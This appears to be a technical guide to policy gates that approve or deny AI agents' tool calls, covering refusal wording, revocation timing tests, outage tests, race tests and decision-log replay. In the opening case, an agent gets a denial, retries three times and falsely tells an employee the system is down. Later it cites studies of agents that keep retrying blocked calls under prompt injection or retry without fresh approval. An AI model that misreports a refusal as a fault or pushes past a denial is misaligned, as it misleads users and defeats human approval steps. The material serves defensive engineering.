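The blog post *Secure Agents* describes a hypothetical but plausible case. An employee asks an HR agent to cancel a contract worth more than $10,000. The procurement system requires a manager's approval, so a policy server refuses the call, but the agent receives only the status code "403 Forbidden". It tries three times and tells the employee that the system isn't responding. She reports an outage that never happened, and nobody asks the manager for approval.

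*Secure Agents* concludes that the policy check should move into the agent's own process, where it can return a readable reason for its decision. That would weaken the boundary between the check and the agent. A gate outside the process can send the same reason over the network, if the orchestrator passes it to the model.

Experiments support explaining refusals. Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026), in *MetaPermit*, compared three kinds of response on 70 cases that involved prompt-injection attacks:

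| Response to a blocked call | Cases with repeated denials | Cases in which the agent still completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation | 56% | 50% |
| "Tool call denied" | 70% | 33% |
| No message | 77% | 35% |

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller effect with five Qwen models on customer-service tasks. When the guard named the broken rule and gave a hint about how to satisfy it, blocked calls fell from 983 to 719. Part of that drop came from agents proposing fewer forbidden actions in those runs, but attempts per forbidden action also fell, from about 1.6 to 1.4.

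Lian, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *From Denial to Detour*, found that agents can usually distinguish a plainly worded refusal from a fault, but not when the refusal includes repair advice. Refusals should therefore omit such advice, though they can still name a step that the rule itself requires, such as a manager's approval. The sample refusal in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) names the blocked email, gives the reason, and tells the agent not to send email to outside addresses.

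The opposite mistake, reporting a fault as a refusal, can cost customers money. If the engine is down and the agent says that the shop's policy forbids the refund, the customer may give up a valid claim. This could happen with AgenticRei, a prototype policy engine described in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (Joshi, Finin and colleagues, 2026). It turns every exception, time-out or missing rule into a denial. This is a safe way to fail, but the agent receives a policy-violation message even if the only problem was a time-out.

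The refund desk needs at least three messages:

| What happened | Message to the agent | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|
| A rule forbids the refund | "Refused: this refund is above the limit. A manager can approve an exception." | Explain this to the customer and don't try again |
| The gate can't get a decision | "No decision: the policy service is unreachable. The refund is saved as pending." | Tell the customer about the delay and don't submit it again |
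| The payment service hasn't replied | "Outcome unknown: this refund may already have gone out." | Wait for the shop to find out |

Each message should also carry a code that the orchestrator can read, so that software can block a pointless retry without relying on the model. The code also lets monitoring tools count rejections caused by errors separately from real refusals, as Kubernetes does. If the shop's refusals triple at 12:01, the finance team can see whether the new limit or a broken engine is responsible.

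A retry after a fault may need a new approval. In a case from *NOMOS* (2026), a customer confirmed a booking, the first attempt failed because of a formatting error, and the agent tried again without asking. The gate blocked the second attempt because the first had used up the confirmation. Asking again can protect the customer, since an agent that repairs a failed request may also change what the customer agreed to, though it seems strict when the request is identical.

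### Timing a revocation at every gate

The shop can find out how long a revocation really takes by withdrawing a test permission:

1. Create a test agent that may refund one cent to an account owned by the shop.
2. Send one request a second to each of the 20 gates directly, since a load balancer might skip some of them.
3. Send the same requests from a control agent that keeps its permission.
4. Revoke the test agent's permission and note the time.
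5. For each gate, record the last request that it accepts from the test agent. Also record the last payment that the payment service makes, in case a queue holds earlier requests.

One computer should send the requests and the revocation, so that all the times come from the same clock. A control agent, whose access is not revoked, shows whether the gate has crashed. A crashed gate rejects both agents, and without the control it would seem to have enforced the revocation.

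The slowest gate's delay matters most, and a single run may miss the worst case. If the gates poll every 60 seconds at independent, random moments, the chance that none of the 20 gates takes longer than 57 seconds is 36% in one run (0.95^20). The chance that this happens in all of five runs at random times is 0.6%.

### Cutting the network and sending bad rules

To test an outage, the team should silently drop the messages between gate 7 and the centre. Switching off the central server is a less demanding test, because the gate's computer may get an immediate error and never reach the time-out. While gate 7 is cut off, the team changes the refund limit and sends one request of each kind. Lookups should continue until the rules are ten minutes old, refunds should become pending, and a pause should work. In a similar test, He and Yu's broker passed by rejecting every request once its five-second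 cache had expired.

The test should continue after the connection returns. An $80 refund saved before the change should now get an answer under the new limit, and no customer should receive two payments. The team should then repeat the test with replies that arrive just after the time-out, and with a connection that fails in only one direction. In the latter case, the centre may still receive the gate's status reports and show the gate as healthy even though no new rules are reaching it.

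The team also needs to send one gate three kinds of bad rules:

- An old bundle with a valid signature and the $500 limit. The gate should reject it or refuse to act on it.
- A bundle with one altered byte. The gate should keep its current rules and report an error.
- A correctly signed bundle with no refund limit in it. Refunds should fail, but the engine shouldn't crash, as Google's did in June 2025.

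### Racing a revocation against a payment

A revocation sent at a random moment will rarely fall between the final check and the payment, so the tester has to force it into that gap, as Zheng and colleagues did. The shop can add a pause just after the check in a test copy of the payment service. The tester withdraws the approval during the pause, and then the service continues.

If the check and the payment are a single database command, the tester cannot pause between them, but can instead send the revocation and the payment at the same moment, many times. In the database's own record, every successful payment should come before the revocation. If the design uses short reservations, a payment may come after the revocation, but only before the reservation expires.

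### Replaying decisions from the log

In a replay, the team runs logged requests through the rules in force at the time and compares the answers with the logged ones. Sankar and colleagues replayed 7,720 decisions and got the same answer every time. This worked because their log contained the facts behind each decision as well as the decision.

For each decision, AgenticRei logs the rule that matched, the time taken, the issuers of the agent's credentials and a hash of the loaded policy. At the refund desk, that hash would show whether gate 7 was using the rules from before or after noon when it paid $80. But nobody can recover the rules from a hash, so the shop has to keep a copy of every version. If the limit is stored as data, the hash has to cover the data as well.

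The log leaves out the values the engine compared. For example, it would record that a rule used the amount but not that the amount was $80, so a replay would have nothing to compare with $50. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that fully reproducing a decision would require logging the request data the engine received. They also describe the log as append-only but not tamper-evident, so an administrator with storage access could alter a record without leaving a trace.

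Storing every value would fix the replay but would also put customers' details in the log. Replacing an amount with its hash offers little protection, because there are only 50,000 amounts up to $500, counting in cents, and someone could hash them all to find the match. Encrypting the values and deleting the key after a set period is a better compromise, although replays become impossible after that.

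For each decision, the refund desk should record:

- the request number, the gate, the agent and the time on the gate's clock
- the action and its arguments
- the role, order data and daily total that the engine used, or the exact versions of them
- the policy hash and the version of the engine
- the answer, the rule behind it, and whether the cause was a refusal or a fault.

A log of decisions doesn't show what happened afterwards. He and Yu sign separate records for refusals and for attempted changes. Each attempt record contains the start and end times, the result and, where available, a hash of the target's state afterwards. With both kinds of record, the shop can find refunds that a gate allowed but the payment service never made. A replay can't show that the recorded facts were true. If an order system wrongly listed the kettle at $40, the replay would repeat the mistake.

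### Measures and example thresholds

These thresholds are illustrations for the refund desk, not industry standards:

| Measure | Example of a pass |
|---|---|
| Time from an urgent revocation to the last accepted action at the slowest gate | At most 10 seconds in each of five runs |
| Time from an ordinary rule change to enforcement at the slowest gate | At most 2 minutes |
| Age of the rules when a disconnected gate stops lookups | At most 10 minutes |
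| Refunds paid by a disconnected gate | None in 300 attempts |
| Pauses that work during an outage | All of 100 |
| Actions allowed under an old or corrupt bundle | None at any gate |
| Payments after a revocation in forced races, beyond any reservation's lifetime | None in 1,000 attempts |
| Replayed decisions that match the log | All, in a sample of 10,000 |
| Refusals and faults that agents explain correctly to customers | At least 98 of 100 of each |

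When the target is zero failures, the number of attempts determines how low a failure rate the test can support. If no failure occurs in *n* independent attempts, the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Three hundred clean attempts support a rate below 1%, and 1,000 support a rate below 0.3%, but only for the conditions that the test covered. The shop should repeat the tests after any change to the gates, the network or the way rules reach them, and repeat the message test whenever it changes the model.
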